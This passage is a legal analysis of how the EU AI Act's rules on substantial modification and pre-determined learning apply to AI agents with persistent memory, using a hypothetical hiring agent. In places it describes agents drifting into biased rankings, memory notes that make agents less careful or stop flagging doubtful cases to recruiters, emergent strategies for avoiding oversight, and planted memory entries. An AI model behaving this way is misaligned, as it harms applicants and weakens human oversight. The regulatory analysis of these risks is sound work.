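The rules are stricter for biometric systems, whose providers may choose internal control only if they have applied the relevant harmonised standards (official technical standards that support the Act) or, where applicable, common specifications issued by the Commission. According to the European Commission's text of Article 43, the provider must use a notified body if no such standards or specifications exist, or if it has applied a standard only in part. For a biometric system that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, the market surveillance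 authority acts as the notified body.

Products such as medical devices follow the assessment procedure in their own legislation, and that assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. According to recital 18 of the Digital Omnibus, this also applies when a system is covered by a product law listed in Section A of Annex I and has a use listed in Annex III.

Under Annex VII, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, so the provider has to pay for an outside review and wait for the result. This review also benefits the people the system affects, because certificates for Annex III systems last at most four years under Article 44, and the notified body must reassess the system before extending them. A hiring agent has no certificate, so there is no expiry date to trigger a reassessment. Its provider must monitor it in use, but could in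 principle rely on one conformity assessment for as long as it believes no substantial modification has occurred.

A new conformity assessment may not require the provider to repeat all its earlier work. Schnurr reports that, under the Blue Guide's approach, a manufacturer need not repeat tests or produce new documents for aspects that the modification does not affect. If an update changes how the hiring agent weighs experience, the provider would have to test accuracy and bias again, and perhaps rewrite the guidance for recruiters. It could reuse its evidence on logging if the logs work as before. But changing one instruction to a language model can alter its behaviour elsewhere, so the provider would need some evidence that the other parts are unaffected before relying on earlier results for them.

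Article 43(4) applies even when a system stays with its current deployer, so a change to only one employer's copy could require that copy to be assessed again. A provider can manage this when a customer orders an unusual version of a product, but it would be much harder with 400 customers whose agents had all changed in different ways.

### Systems sold before the rules apply

An older system loses the grace period in Article 111(2) if it undergoes a significant change in design, which is a different test from substantial modification. The legislator could hardly have used the latter test, because it compares a change with the initial conformity assessment, and many older systems will never have had one under the Act.

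A substantial modification leads to a new assessment of a system that was already subject to the high-risk rules, whereas a significant design change brings an older system under those rules for the first time. According to recital 39 of the Digital Omnibus, the older system's provider must then comply with all the provisions for high-risk systems, including those on conformity assessment. The provider may have to create technical documentation and a risk management process for a product it designed years earlier, which gives it a strong incentive to describe later changes as minor.

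Recital 39 is not entirely consistent about the threshold for losing the grace period. It first requires that the design "remains unchanged", but then makes the loss depend on a "significant change". Since Article 111(2) itself uses the word "significant", minor design changes should not end the grace period. Neither the article nor the recital covers a change to a single copy, but if one employer alters the design of its own copy, it would be odd for every other customer's copy to lose the grace period as well.

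The grace period does not cover the banned practices in Article 5. A hiring system that inferred applicants' emotions from their faces could fall under the ban on emotion recognition at work, no matter when it was sold.

### Official guidance

Article 96(1)(c) requires the Commission to issue guidelines on how the rules on substantial modification work in practice. The European Commission's *Article 96*, the official consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, sets no deadline for them. The Digital Omnibus set a deadline of 1 August 2027, but only for new guidelines on how the Act fits together with other product laws.

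The European Commission planned to develop guidelines on substantial modification during 2026, according to its *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Interoperable Europe's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act through clear guidance* (2026), a notice on an EU portal dated 30 January, also announced guidance for that year. In June, Schnurr cited draft guidelines for classifying systems as high-risk but described those on substantial modification as forthcoming. As of October 2026, the guidelines on substantial modification still appear to be unpublished.

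Schnurr's proposals show what such guidelines could contain. Besides general criteria, he suggests sorting changes by whether they occur in the model, the surrounding system (such as new tools, data sources or standing instructions), the safeguards, or the arrangements for human oversight. He also suggests listing examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial, as regulators already do for medical device software. A provider could then look up a model replacement or a new cut-off score without first having to decide what "affected" means.

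Only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act, but guidelines would still matter in practice because Article 99 requires member states to take them into account in their rules on penalties. National supervisors can also publish their own advice. Spain's supervisor, AESIA, has a guide to conformity assessment, but it does not bind authorities in other member states, so a provider selling the same agent in Spain and France could not rely on it in France.

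## Is a memory entry a change to the AI system?

A memory entry is probably a change to the AI system if it alters how the agent handles later cases, and not otherwise. This is an interpretation, since neither the AI Act nor official guidance settles the point. A change to the AI system is the first condition for a substantial modification under Article 3(23), so the provider needs to check the other conditions only if the entry is a change.

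### The case for treating memory as data

The provider's best argument that a memory entry does not change the system is that the agent processes its memory as input, as it does CVs. A shop's customer database gains new rows every day, and nobody reassesses the database software after each one. In the formula y ~ π(· | x, m), a new entry changes m, the retrieved material, but not the model π. A working system should give different outputs for different material. Article 3(1) also distinguishes an AI system from "the input it receives".

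This argument fits a growing case file well. Suppose the agent keeps a file on each applicant and adds a certificate that arrived late. That applicant may move up the ranking, but the agent still judges everyone by the same standard. Treating every entry as a change would also be hard in practice, since a provider with 400 customers and 300 entries per customer would have 120,000 changes to consider.

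However, the Act describes learning as change. Under Recital 12, adaptiveness refers to self-learning capabilities, "allowing the system to change while in use". For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) exempts some "changes to the high-risk AI system and its performance" from counting as substantial modifications. The exemption would be pointless if nothing a system learned could change it. Neither passage mentions weights, though a provider could argue that self-learning means updating them. Article 15(4) also requires that systems that continue to learn be developed to limit the risk of biased outputs influencing the input for future operations. A memory entry is an output that later becomes input, so calling it input does not take it outside the rules on learning.

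Even if memory is data, a change in data can matter legally. *Update Opacity* (2026) classifies changes to high-risk systems by their legal relevance. It treats material changes in data as relevant to conformity and as a possible reason for a new assessment. Its argument rests on data governance, which under Article 10 mainly concerns the data used to train and test a model, so it applies to memory only by analogy.

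There is a similar overlap with data protection law, because one memory entry can be both personal data and a working part of the system. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data protection authority issued guidance on agents in February 2026, in which it wants companies to separate persistent memory by user and task, limit how long they keep it and make it erasable. They add that where memory also drives behaviour, the conformity assessment also calls for memory that has limits and that people can inspect and erase.

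Storing the memory in the employer's own database would probably not help the provider either. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification treat several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, according to Mondaq's legal summary, *EU AI Act*. This stops companies from escaping the rules by splitting a system up. The objection to artificial splits applies equally to modifications, although the draft is about classification and a memory file is not an AI system on its own.

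### The case for treating memory as an instruction

Article 3(23) does not require a change to have a human author. Suppose an engineer at the provider adds a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the software gives the model before every request: "When two applicants score the same, put the one without a gap in employment first." Almost anyone would call that a change to the system. If the agent instead writes the same sentence in its memory and the software loads it before every ranking, the model reads the same words and the same applicants lose out. If only the engineer's sentence counted, a provider could avoid reassessment by letting the agent write the rules.

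Schnurr's proposed typology of changes supports the comparison. Its system-level changes include revised system prompts "that unlock new capabilities" and agent scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). The list does not mention memory, and Schnurr does not claim that every item on it is a substantial modification.

Memory can still affect most of the levels he distinguishes, though not the model itself, because its weights stay fixed. A tie-breaking rule works at the system level, like a revised prompt. A note that the recruiter dislikes being asked for confirmation weakens a safeguard. If the agent then stops pointing out doubtful rankings, human oversight suffers as well.

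Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, also treats edits to instruction text as changes to the AI system. The harness is the instructions, tool logic and building blocks around the model. Akhtyamov argues that in credit checks only the harness should be allowed to evolve, because a supervisor can compare two versions of a text but not two sets of weights. He treats edits to the harness as changes that the provider has to determine in advance under Article 43(4). In his survey of self-improving agents, he lists memory alongside prompts, workflows and code as something that evolves. However, he describes his reading of the Act as a design argument, not a compliance opinion.

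Comparing a memory entry to a system prompt can make too many things count as modifications. A recruiter who types "show me people with a forklift licence first" also gives the model an instruction, and it would be absurd to call every request a modification. Persistence explains part of the difference, since such a request ends with the session and a memory entry lasts. But user settings last too. If a recruiter sets the agent to give more weight to experience, the setting affects every ranking until someone reverses it.

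A setting is best seen as a change the provider has foreseen, because the provider wrote the options and could test them before sale. Two sliders with five positions each allow 25 combinations, which is few enough to test. Free text has no such limit, so a provider that supplies an empty memory has tested very little of what the agent may later write there.

### Sorting entries by what they do

A middle position treats a note as data, a rule as configuration and a skill as new software. The case for calling a memory entry a change to the system is strongest for skills. If the agent writes a script that calculates applicants' months of work and runs it for every ranking, the system contains code that did not exist when the provider assessed it. If that script counted the same months twice when an applicant held two part-time jobs at once, the error would affect every applicant who had held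 such jobs.

These labels are easy to apply but often wrong. A note such as the one about Lyon can work like a rule, while a script may only rename files. Liang and colleagues found that the breadth of a note did not reliably predict the harm it caused, which is another reason not to sort entries by their wording.

It would be better to ask whether an entry changes how the agent treats people whom the entry does not describe. Take two applicants, A and B, neither of whom appears in entry e. The entry leaves the standard alone if

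A ranks above B with memory m ⇔ A ranks above B with memory m + e

for every such pair. A language model can give different answers to the same request, so a tester would need to repeat both rankings. If the order reversed more often than chance variation could explain, the entry would have changed the standard by which the agent judges people.

| Stored item | Effect on people it does not describe | A change to the system? |
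|---|---|---|
| New row in a customer database | None | No |
| Growing file on one applicant | None, if the agent uses it only for that applicant | No |
| Search index with newly added CVs | More people appear, but two earlier applicants usually keep their order | Usually not |
| Recruiter's setting that gives experience more weight | Can reverse the order of many pairs | Yes, but normally foreseen |
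| Lesson from one case that the agent applies to others | Can reverse the order of many pairs | Yes |

The search index is a borderline case. Some search methods give a word less weight as it becomes more common in the collection, so adding CVs can reverse the ranking of two that were already there. The provider can study this effect before sale because it follows from a fixed formula.

The Act does not contain this test, which is an inference from the purpose of Article 3(23). The test can give a different answer from the definition's separate condition that compliance be affected, although one objection is that effects belong only under that condition. For example, a rule that favours forklift licences for warehouse jobs may reorder the applicants and still leave the agent fully compliant.

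### How lawyers and researchers classify memory

Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an agent's behaviour can change during use:

- **Anticipated adaptive behaviour** includes choosing a tool from a documented list, learning from context within a session and retrieving documents to answer a request. It is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it and assessed its risks.
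- **Continuous learning** means updating the weights from experience in use, or shifting the system's decision boundaries through online learning. It is a candidate for substantial modification if the first assessment did not cover it.
- **Emergent behavioural drift** includes new patterns of tool use, work beyond the documented uses and strategies for avoiding oversight. It also includes persistent cross-session memory "that shifts its operational profile over time". Nannini and colleagues call this the hardest case.

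A memory full of interview dates would hardly count as drift, which involves a shift in the agent's operational profile. Nannini and colleagues argue that if a provider cannot detect and describe drift, it cannot show that the agent is still within the limits it assessed. They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements, but not that drift is always a substantial modification. An agent whose memory the provider can trace might meet the requirements, even if its behaviour has shifted.

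The categories also overlap. An agent usually reads its memory by retrieving stored text, which is a form of anticipated behaviour. In ordinary retrieval, somebody chose the documents, but an agent writes its own memory, and perhaps nobody has tested the agent with that text. A provider that documents the memory function has anticipated that the agent will store lessons, but not necessarily which ones.

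The law firm Bristows takes the same classification from Nannini and colleagues, so its agreement adds little independent support. It warns that all three kinds of change may look identical from the outside. In a separate point about documentation, Bristows argues that an agent's tools, memory and permissions continue to shape its operating limits after deployment. This groups memory with things that most engineers would call parts of the system, which is hard to reconcile with the view that an entry is only data.

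### Memory has no release date

Product law developed around changes made on a specific date, such as a workshop fitting a stronger motor or a manufacturer releasing new firmware. Nannini and colleagues argue that the Blue Guide's test suits such changes but not an agent whose behaviour shifts as its memory accumulates. They consider this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework. If nobody can say when the hiring agent became a different product, the provider will struggle to establish when its duty to reassess began.

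The objection overstates how continuously memory changes. The software writes each entry at a particular moment, in a form that it can log. The changes are therefore separate events, though hundreds of small ones are inconvenient for a provider to deal with. Article 3(23) also sets no minimum speed or size for a change, so the provider can compare the agent it assessed, which had an empty memory, with the agent that now has 300 entries, and treat the whole difference as the change.

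Schnurr's suggested periodic check of cumulative changes would work this way. Nannini and colleagues propose saving versions of the agent's memory, tools and permissions at set intervals, and Bristows recommends documenting a baseline against which the provider can date and measure later changes. With monthly copies, a provider could tell in which month a shift occurred, which is probably precise enough for a legal duty to reassess.

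Akhtyamov would go further and test every edit before it takes effect. He simulated a compliance check that flagged cases for review, then changed the rule the check had to apply, so that the old version raised too many false alarms. The software proposed edits, and a gate decided whether to admit them. For an edit that corrected b errors of the targeted kind and introduced c new ones among n cases, the improvement was

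g = (b − c) / n

The gate accepted an edit only if the improvement was statistically significant and no more than 0.5% of previously correct cases became wrong. One proposed edit would have made the check ignore people on official lists. Among 4,561 cases, it removed 287 false alarms and added 4, an improvement of 6.2 percentage points. But it would have turned 864 of 6,696 correct decisions (12.9%) into errors, so the gate rejected it.

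Over 90 runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed edits, and none of the admitted edits increased errors on the past cases Akhtyamov had set aside for checking. With a simpler check that looked only at recent visible errors, the system admitted 550 edits, 309 of them harmful. This happened because analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of the others, so an edit that stopped flagging people looked like an improvement. A hiring agent gets similarly incomplete feedback, because recruiters mostly see the applicants it ranks highly.

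The simulation shows that a self-modifying system can produce dated and tested changes, but only under favourable conditions. It used no language model, and all the edits came from a fixed menu that included the correct repair. In the hardest scenario, the gate blocked that repair in half the runs. The study has not been peer-reviewed. Free-text memory would be harder to test, because an entry can affect cases unrelated to the one that prompted it.

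### One assessed product, many memories

A conformity assessment covers every copy of the hiring agent, but after a few months the copies no longer behave alike. Ferrario (2026) argues in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* that the Act's rules on substantial modification provide a way to decide whether a system remains the same over time. The Act has no equivalent test for whether two systems in use at the same time count as the same. EU rules on medicines and medical devices do have tests of similarity, which allow evidence about one product to support another, but hiring tools have no product law of their own that could provide such a test.

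The gap matters whenever a provider tests one copy and relies on the result for others. Ferrario proposes that two systems are the same at time t if they have

- the same function
- the same trustworthiness profile, meaning the requirements that define proper working, such as accuracy and fairness
- the same trustworthiness level at t, meaning how well they meet those requirements.

All copies of the hiring agent pass this test on the day of sale. Six months later, one copy may have a gender gap of 2 percentage points and another a gap of 7. They still share a function and a profile, but their levels differ, so good results for the first copy are weak evidence of how the second performs.

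Ferrario offers the test as a way of thinking about audits, not as a proven compliance procedure. A regulator would need to add a tolerance, because applied literally, the test would treat two copies as different systems if a gap were 2.1 points instead of 2.0. Ferrario also combines all the requirements into a single level, which could hide a serious fault. A copy that had become more accurate but less fair might score the same as an unchanged one. The Act's requirements apply separately, so comparing copies on each requirement would be safer.

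A provider might reply that it assessed the design, including the ability to write memory, and that every copy still has that design. This reply is fair only if the provider tested the agent with a realistic range of memories.

Article 43(4) can require a new assessment of a single copy, so the remaining problem is the number of assessments. Checking 400 copies every month would take 4,800 test runs a year, which software could handle. People would then have to examine only the copies whose results fell outside set limits.

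### Why the rules for general-purpose models do not settle the question

The Commission has published a numerical test for modifying a general-purpose model. Under its guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies such a model can become the provider of a new one if the change is significant for the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model. The modification should use more than a third of the original amount:

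C(modification) / C(original) > 1/3

If the original training took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the modification would have to take more than 10²⁴ to pass the one-third threshold. Writing memory involves no training, so it adds nothing toward that threshold, however many entries the agent stores. A provider might conclude that if even a large retraining run falls below the threshold, a few hundred lines of text cannot be a substantial modification.

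The compute indicator does not settle whether a memory entry changes an AI system. It helps decide who has the duties of a model provider, whereas Article 3(23) concerns changes to the system built on the model. Rewriting the hiring agent's system prompt also uses no training compute, yet Schnurr lists revised prompts among system-level changes. Compute is also a poor measure of changed behaviour, since a single note changed what the models did in Liang and colleagues' experiment, without any training.

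## Does the exception for pre-determined learning cover an agent's memory?

The exception in Article 43(4) probably covers an agent's memory only if the provider set limits before sale on how the memory may change the agent's behaviour, and tested the agent against those limits. A general statement that the agent learns from experience is unlikely to be enough. This is one interpretation, and the wording also allows stricter and looser ones.

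### The conditions

In the European Commission's text, the second subparagraph of Article 43(4) exempts changes from counting as substantial modifications if they meet all of these conditions:

- The high-risk system continues to learn after its sale or first use.
- The provider pre-determined the changes to the system "and its performance".
- The provider did so at the moment of the initial conformity assessment.
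- The changes are part of the technical documentation described in Annex IV, point 2(f).

The exception covers pre-determined changes to the system "and its performance". A provider that describes only how its hiring agent stores and retrieves text has left out how the stored text may affect the accuracy and fairness of the rankings.

The timing condition excludes later additions. If the provider sells the agent without a memory and adds one in an update a year later, the exception cannot apply, because the provider pre-determined nothing about the memory at the first assessment. But if the update is a substantial modification, Recital 128 treats the result as a new system, and the provider can pre-determine what that system may learn at its own assessment. A provider can therefore widen the limits on what the agent may learn, but only by assessing the agent again.

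Point 2(f) of *Annex IV* requires the documentation to include a "detailed description" of the pre-determined changes, along with the technical solutions that keep the system compliant as it changes. Point 2(g) requires dated and signed test reports, including reports on those changes, and the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts. Under the EU's Digital Omnibus, start-ups and other smaller firms may supply this information on a simplified form, which the European Commission must draw up. Their documentation must still contain the elements listed in Annex IV and demonstrate compliance, so a start-up could not leave out its agent's memory.

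Article 13(3)(c), in the European Commission's *Article 13*, also requires the instructions for use that customers receive to include any changes that the provider pre-determined at the initial assessment. A provider that leaves them out breaches Article 13 but does not necessarily lose the exception, although the omission would make it harder to argue that it had settled the changes in advance.

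Good instructions also help the employer, because Article 26(5), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system on the basis of its instructions. An employer can check a promise that the gap between men and women on the shortlist will stay below 5 percentage points, but it can do very little if it is told only that the agent learns.

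### Does an agent "continue to learn" if its weights never change?

The Act does not define learning. The European Commission's *Recital 128* comes closest, describing the exempt changes as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Memory fits this phrase well. The hiring agent's function is to rank applicants, and after it stores a lesson about work experience, it ranks them differently without anyone telling it to.

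Reasonable arguments support a narrower reading, under which only systems that update their weights continue to learn. The same recital refers to changes "to the algorithm", which in machine learning often means the trained model, and writing to memory does not change the model. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, when a deployed system that learned would normally have done so by adjusting its own parameters. EU courts also tend to interpret exceptions strictly, and this one removes a safeguard for people such as job applicants. The classification by Nannini and colleagues also separates persistent memory from continuous learning.

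The broader reading is more convincing. "Algorithm" can also mean the whole procedure by which a system reaches its results, and in an agent this includes the stored rules and scripts. Schnurr thinks the exception may cover performance changes based on user interactions or feedback from the operating environment. The hiring agent learns from both. But he calls this "online learning", a term engineers usually use for updating a model.

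The best argument that memory counts as learning comes from Article 15(4), which requires providers of systems that "continue to learn" to control feedback loops. If memory were not learning, an agent could read back its own biased conclusions for months without falling under the rule written for that problem. Article 43(4), which contains the exception, also refers to systems that "continue to learn", and the phrase should mean the same thing in both places. A provider that claims the exception for its agent's memory therefore has to accept the duty on feedback loops too.

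Under the narrower reading, the provider could still argue that it foresaw the changes in the first assessment, which would take them outside the definition in Article 3(23).

Even on the broader reading, the recital covers only changes in how a system carries out its existing functions. A script that counts months of employment more precisely adapts an existing function, but one that searches for applicants on social media adds a new function, and the exception should not apply just because the agent wrote the script itself. Article 43(4) also does not mention the intended purpose, so learning that takes the agent into a new use probably falls outside the exception too.

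### What must the provider determine in advance?

"Pre-determined" is an odd word to use about learning, because a provider that knew exactly what its agent would learn could build the lessons in before sale. The provider might have to determine the content of the changes, the process that produces them, or limits on their effects. Whether memory can qualify for the exception depends largely on which of these is required.

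Suppose the provider of the hiring agent is choosing between two declarations for its technical documentation. The open declaration is one sentence: "The agent learns from experience and adapts its rankings to the employer's needs." The bounded declaration is longer:

- The agent may store job requirements that a recruiter has confirmed, equivalences between qualifications, and scripts that calculate dates or durations.
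- It may not store anything about sex, age, health, family, ethnic origin or gaps in employment, or any instruction about when to consult the recruiter.
- On a fixed set of 2,000 test applications, the difference between the shares of equally qualified men and women who reach the shortlist stays at or below 5 percentage points. Accuracy falls no more than 3 points below its level at sale.
- New entries take effect only after the agent has passed these tests with the entries loaded. If it fails, the software discards the entries and notifies the provider.

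#### Content

The strictest reading requires the provider to determine each change in advance. This reading is close to the text. Article 43(4) exempts "changes" that the provider has pre-determined, and Annex IV requires a detailed description of them, which is hard to write for a lesson that nobody had thought of before the system was sold.

On this reading, neither declaration brings free-text memory within the exception. The open one identifies no change, and the bounded one identifies only kinds of entries. The provider cannot know which job requirements recruiters will confirm in Lyon next spring.

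The content reading would exclude most systems that learn anything new, and it is hard to see why the legislator would have written an exception for systems that "continue to learn" and then excluded most learning. The exception would still have some use, because some systems learn by choosing from a closed list, and a provider can test every option before sale. Akhtyamov's compliance check, which has a fixed list of edits, could qualify.

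#### Process

On a looser reading, the provider needs to determine only the mechanism in advance. The provider would document when the agent writes an entry, what feedback it uses, how the software selects entries for a new task and how long it keeps them. Whatever this process produces would then count as pre-determined, even though the provider did not determine the individual entries.

This reading suits the technology, because the process is the part that the provider designs. Under it, the bounded declaration would qualify, and perhaps the open one too if naming the process were enough. A ten-page description of the memory software would certainly qualify, even if it set no limit on the results.

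But the same process can have opposite effects. In Gharat and colleagues' experiment, the same recruitment agent shifted its rankings towards men for some recruiters and towards women for others. A full description of the memory software would have been identical for both groups of recruiters. Article 43(4) requires the provider to determine in advance how the system changes and how its performance changes, and the provider would have determined only the first.

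#### Limits

On the third reading, the provider determines a range within which the system may change. It does not have to predict the individual lessons, but it must decide what they may do and explain how it will keep the agent within the range. In symbols, a memory m qualifies if

m ∈ K and pᵢ(m) ≤ Lᵢ for every i

where K is the set of memories that contain only permitted entries, pᵢ(m) is the i-th measure of harm when the agent uses memory m (such as the gender gap or the loss of accuracy), and Lᵢ is the limit for that measure. The words "for every i" stop a provider from offsetting a wider gender gap against better accuracy.

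Schnurr wants learned changes to stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, and the documentation rules support him. A provider needs some idea of which changes would break compliance before it can describe the "technical solutions adopted to ensure continuous compliance", and its test reports on pre-determined changes require criteria for testing them. US regulators accept comparable advance plans for medical devices that use AI.

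| Reading | Open declaration | Bounded declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Content: the provider determines each change | Rejected | Rejected for free text, but a closed list of entries would pass |
| Process: the provider determines how the agent learns | Accepted only if naming the process is enough | Accepted |
| Limits: the provider determines how far the effects may go | Rejected | Accepted while the agent stays within the limits |

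The limits reading fits the provisions best overall, but it stretches the word "changes", because a range of possible changes is not quite the same as a change that someone has determined. A court that put more weight on this point could adopt the content reading, and providers of agents with free-text memory would then have to rely on Article 3(23) alone.

The bounded declaration shows why the provider needs to restrict both the entries and their effects. If a recruiter confirms that a warehouse job requires a forklift licence and the agent stores this, the entry is of a permitted kind and qualifies if the agent passes the tests. The agent's own guess that the manager in Lyon dislikes applicants without retail experience does not qualify, because no recruiter has confirmed it as a requirement. Suppose a recruiter confirms that applicants need a particular technical diploma, held mostly by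 men, and the gender gap on the test set rises to 6 points. The entry's effect exceeds the limit, but a filter on wording alone would miss this because the entry is of a permitted kind and mentions nothing on the barred list.

Limits also work well for gradual change. The provider compares every version with the same fixed number, so it does not have to decide whether a widening of half a point is substantial.

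But the limits must cover more than the task the agent learns from. In Liang and colleagues' tests, notes from small coding chores made agents less careful in unrelated, high-stakes tasks. A hiring agent could keep its rankings fair but stop warning recruiters about doubtful ones. The bounded declaration bars instructions about when to consult the recruiter, but it contains no test of whether the agent still does so. A better version would include a set of doubtful applications and a minimum share the agent must flag.

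### Could a broad declaration empty the rule?

Providers can choose how broadly to draw the initial assessment, so they have an incentive to declare as much as possible. Schnurr points out that this choice also determines in advance how the burden of reassessment is divided among the companies in the chain. The provider of an agent with memory might try to avoid reassessment altogether by declaring every kind of entry permitted and setting generous limits.

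The main reply is that the provider must assess whatever it declares. Annex IV is binding and requires signed test reports on the pre-determined changes, so the provider cannot declare a range of behaviour and then test the agent only with an empty memory, at one end of that range. Recital 128 also exempts changes only if the provider has pre-determined and "assessed" them. A provider might dismiss the recital as mere explanation, because Article 43(4) does not contain the word "assessed" and a recital cannot add a condition to an article.

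Nor can a provider make unlawful behaviour lawful by declaring it, so the limits themselves have to lie within the law.

These rules make a broad declaration expensive, at least on paper. Suppose the agent could learn any of 20 lessons, each of which is either in its memory or not. That already allows 2²⁰ possible memories, or just over a million, and real entries are free text. The provider can test only a sample. If it tests n randomly chosen memories and none of them breaks the limits, it can say with 95% confidence that the share of such memories that would break them is below about

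3 / n

If a test of 300 memories finds no failures, the true failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%. With 400 customers, this could mean four agents outside the limits. The calculation also assumes that the test memories resemble those that customers' agents will write, which a provider can hardly know before its first sale. Permitting fewer kinds of entries would make the sample more representative, so narrow limits make good evidence easier to get. The provider could also test each real memory before it takes effect, as it promises in the bounded declaration, and rely less on predictions.

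The reply is weaker because the provider of a hiring agent assesses itself. A careless provider could write the open declaration, attach a few tests run with a nearly empty memory, and sell the agent for years. This would break the documentation rules, but nothing would block the sale.

Technical standards do not yet offer much help in setting the limits. Nannini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the draft harmonised standards did not cover memory that builds up across sessions and takes an agent beyond what the provider assessed. A company that follows a published harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Without a standard for memory, the provider has to choose its own limits and be ready to justify them to an authority. Two competitors could reasonably set different limits for the same gap, such as 3 points and 8 points.

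### What does the exception add to the definition?

If every pre-determined change is also a foreseen one, the exception is unnecessary, because Article 3(23) already excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment. Spain's supervisory authority comes close to treating "pre-determined" and "foreseen" as the same. Its non-binding guide to conformity assessment restates the exception as covering changes that the provider has "foreseen" and documented (AESIA, 2025). This may just be a loose paraphrase, since the guide is an introduction for companies and does not discuss the difference.

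Courts usually avoid readings that leave a provision without effect. The exception might protect more changes than the definition in Article 3(23) does. No provider can foresee an individual memory entry, so the definition alone might treat every entry as unforeseen. The exception would then protect entries within pre-determined limits, even though nobody predicted them. Alternatively, the exception might make the rules stricter for learning systems by requiring a provider to document changes in detail, rather than merely foresee them, to avoid reassessment.

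The wording favours the first view. Article 43(4) states only what is *not* a substantial modification, so a change does not become one just by failing to meet the conditions. But the second view has some merit, because the detailed description required by Annex IV would serve little purpose if a provider could fail the exception and then use a single vague sentence to show that it had foreseen the same learning. The provisions work best together if a learned change counts as foreseen only when the documentation is specific enough to satisfy the exception.

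A change outside the limits does not automatically require a new assessment. Suppose a fault in the filter lets the agent store a note that a manager is on parental leave until May. Family matters are on the barred list, so the exception does not cover the entry. But if the agent uses the note only to send questions to the manager's deputy, the entry does not affect compliance or the intended purpose, so it is not a substantial modification. A gender gap of 6 points is more serious, because the provider set the acceptable maximum at 5 in its own risk assessment.

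### What the exception does not excuse

The exception only removes the need for a new conformity assessment, so the agent must still meet the high-risk requirements while it learns. Article 15(1), in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The provider therefore can't treat a decline as a normal side effect of learning, though the requirement can hardly forbid a learning system to improve. The provider must also declare the agent's accuracy in the instructions. For an agent with memory, a minimum level that every copy will maintain would be more useful to the employer than one figure measured with an empty memory.

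Article 20, on corrective action, also continues to apply. Suppose the agent stays within every declared limit but learns to rank deaf applicants lower because several recruiters have complained about difficult telephone interviews. The bounded declaration bars entries about health, but the agent stored only a rule about applicants who ask for written interviews, and none of the tests measures disability. The provider must act once it has reason to consider the agent non-compliant, even if the agent learned exactly as the provider had described. Deleting the rule may be enough for one copy, but the provider should then look for similar rules in other copies and add the missing test.

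Outsiders can also plant entries in an agent's memory. Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised attempts to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. An instruction planted by an attacker would hardly count as a change that the provider pre-determined, even if it looked like a permitted entry.

The duty on feedback loops in Article 15(4) is the one most closely tied to memory. Providers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later input, and must mitigate any loops that remain. The hiring agent has a short loop when it reads an entry it wrote earlier, and a longer one when the managers' hires seem to confirm its earlier rankings. The words "influencing input for future operations" are broad enough to include both.

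A loop can defeat a limit that looks comfortable on the day of sale. Suppose each month's rankings add a fraction k to the existing gender gap. Starting from g₀, the gap after t months is

g(t) = g₀(1 + k)ᵗ

With a starting gap of 2 points and k = 0.1, the first month adds only 0.2 points, but the gap passes 5 points in the tenth month and reaches 6.3 after a year. If the provider halves k to 0.05, the gap is 3.6 points after a year and passes 5 in the nineteenth month. These numbers are invented, and a real loop need not grow so regularly, but they show why slowing a loop is not always enough and why testing only the first few months of learning can mislead.

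Article 15(4) requires providers to *develop* the system to control these loops, so they cannot wait for the gap to appear. The hiring agent's provider could prevent the agent from treating hires from its own shortlist as proof of a good ranking. The provider could also add a few randomly chosen applicants from further down the list to each shortlist, which would give the agent evidence that might contradict its lessons. Employers may dislike this because some of the extra interviews will be wasted.

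To measure bias by ethnic origin or disability in such loops, the provider may need sensitive personal data. Article 4a, which the Digital Omnibus added, permits providers of high-risk systems to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. Providers must protect the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deployers may do the same under the same safeguards, and the article specifically mentions cases where outputs influence later inputs. An employer could therefore help to check its own copy of the agent, although Article 4a does not oblige it to.

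## How do other product rules treat software that changes after sale?

Under most other product rules, the test is whether a change brings a new or greater risk that the manufacturer did not assess before sale. None of the laws discussed here mentions an agent's memory, so they help only by analogy. But the analogy has some legal weight, because Recital 128 of the AI Act ties substantial modification to its existing meaning in EU product law.

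### Security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/2847) sets security requirements for hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Article 3(30) defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that affects the product's compliance with the essential cybersecurity requirements, or that modifies the intended purpose for which the product was assessed. The wording is close to the AI Act's, but the article does not exempt changes the manufacturer foresaw. Recital 39 supplies this exemption by treating a change as substantial where it alters the level of risk and the manufacturer's risk assessment did not consider the altered risk.

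The European Commission published draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act in March 2026 and the final version, C(2026) 5252, on 27 July. According to the Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, the final text is non-binding and contains 67 practical examples.

Under the draft, manufacturers should check whether an update introduces new or increased risks, and whether the original risk assessment already dealt with them. This is relevant to the dispute about when a change "affects" compliance under the AI Act, because the Commission had to interpret the same verb in the Cyber Resilience Act. It gave the verb a risk-based meaning, so an update that only makes a product safer does not normally count as a substantial modification. Schnurr wants the two laws to stay aligned as far as possible, and it would be odd for the Commission's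 AI Act guidelines to interpret the verb differently. However, a recital in the Cyber Resilience Act about the level of risk supports the risk-based meaning, and Recital 128 of the AI Act has no equivalent.

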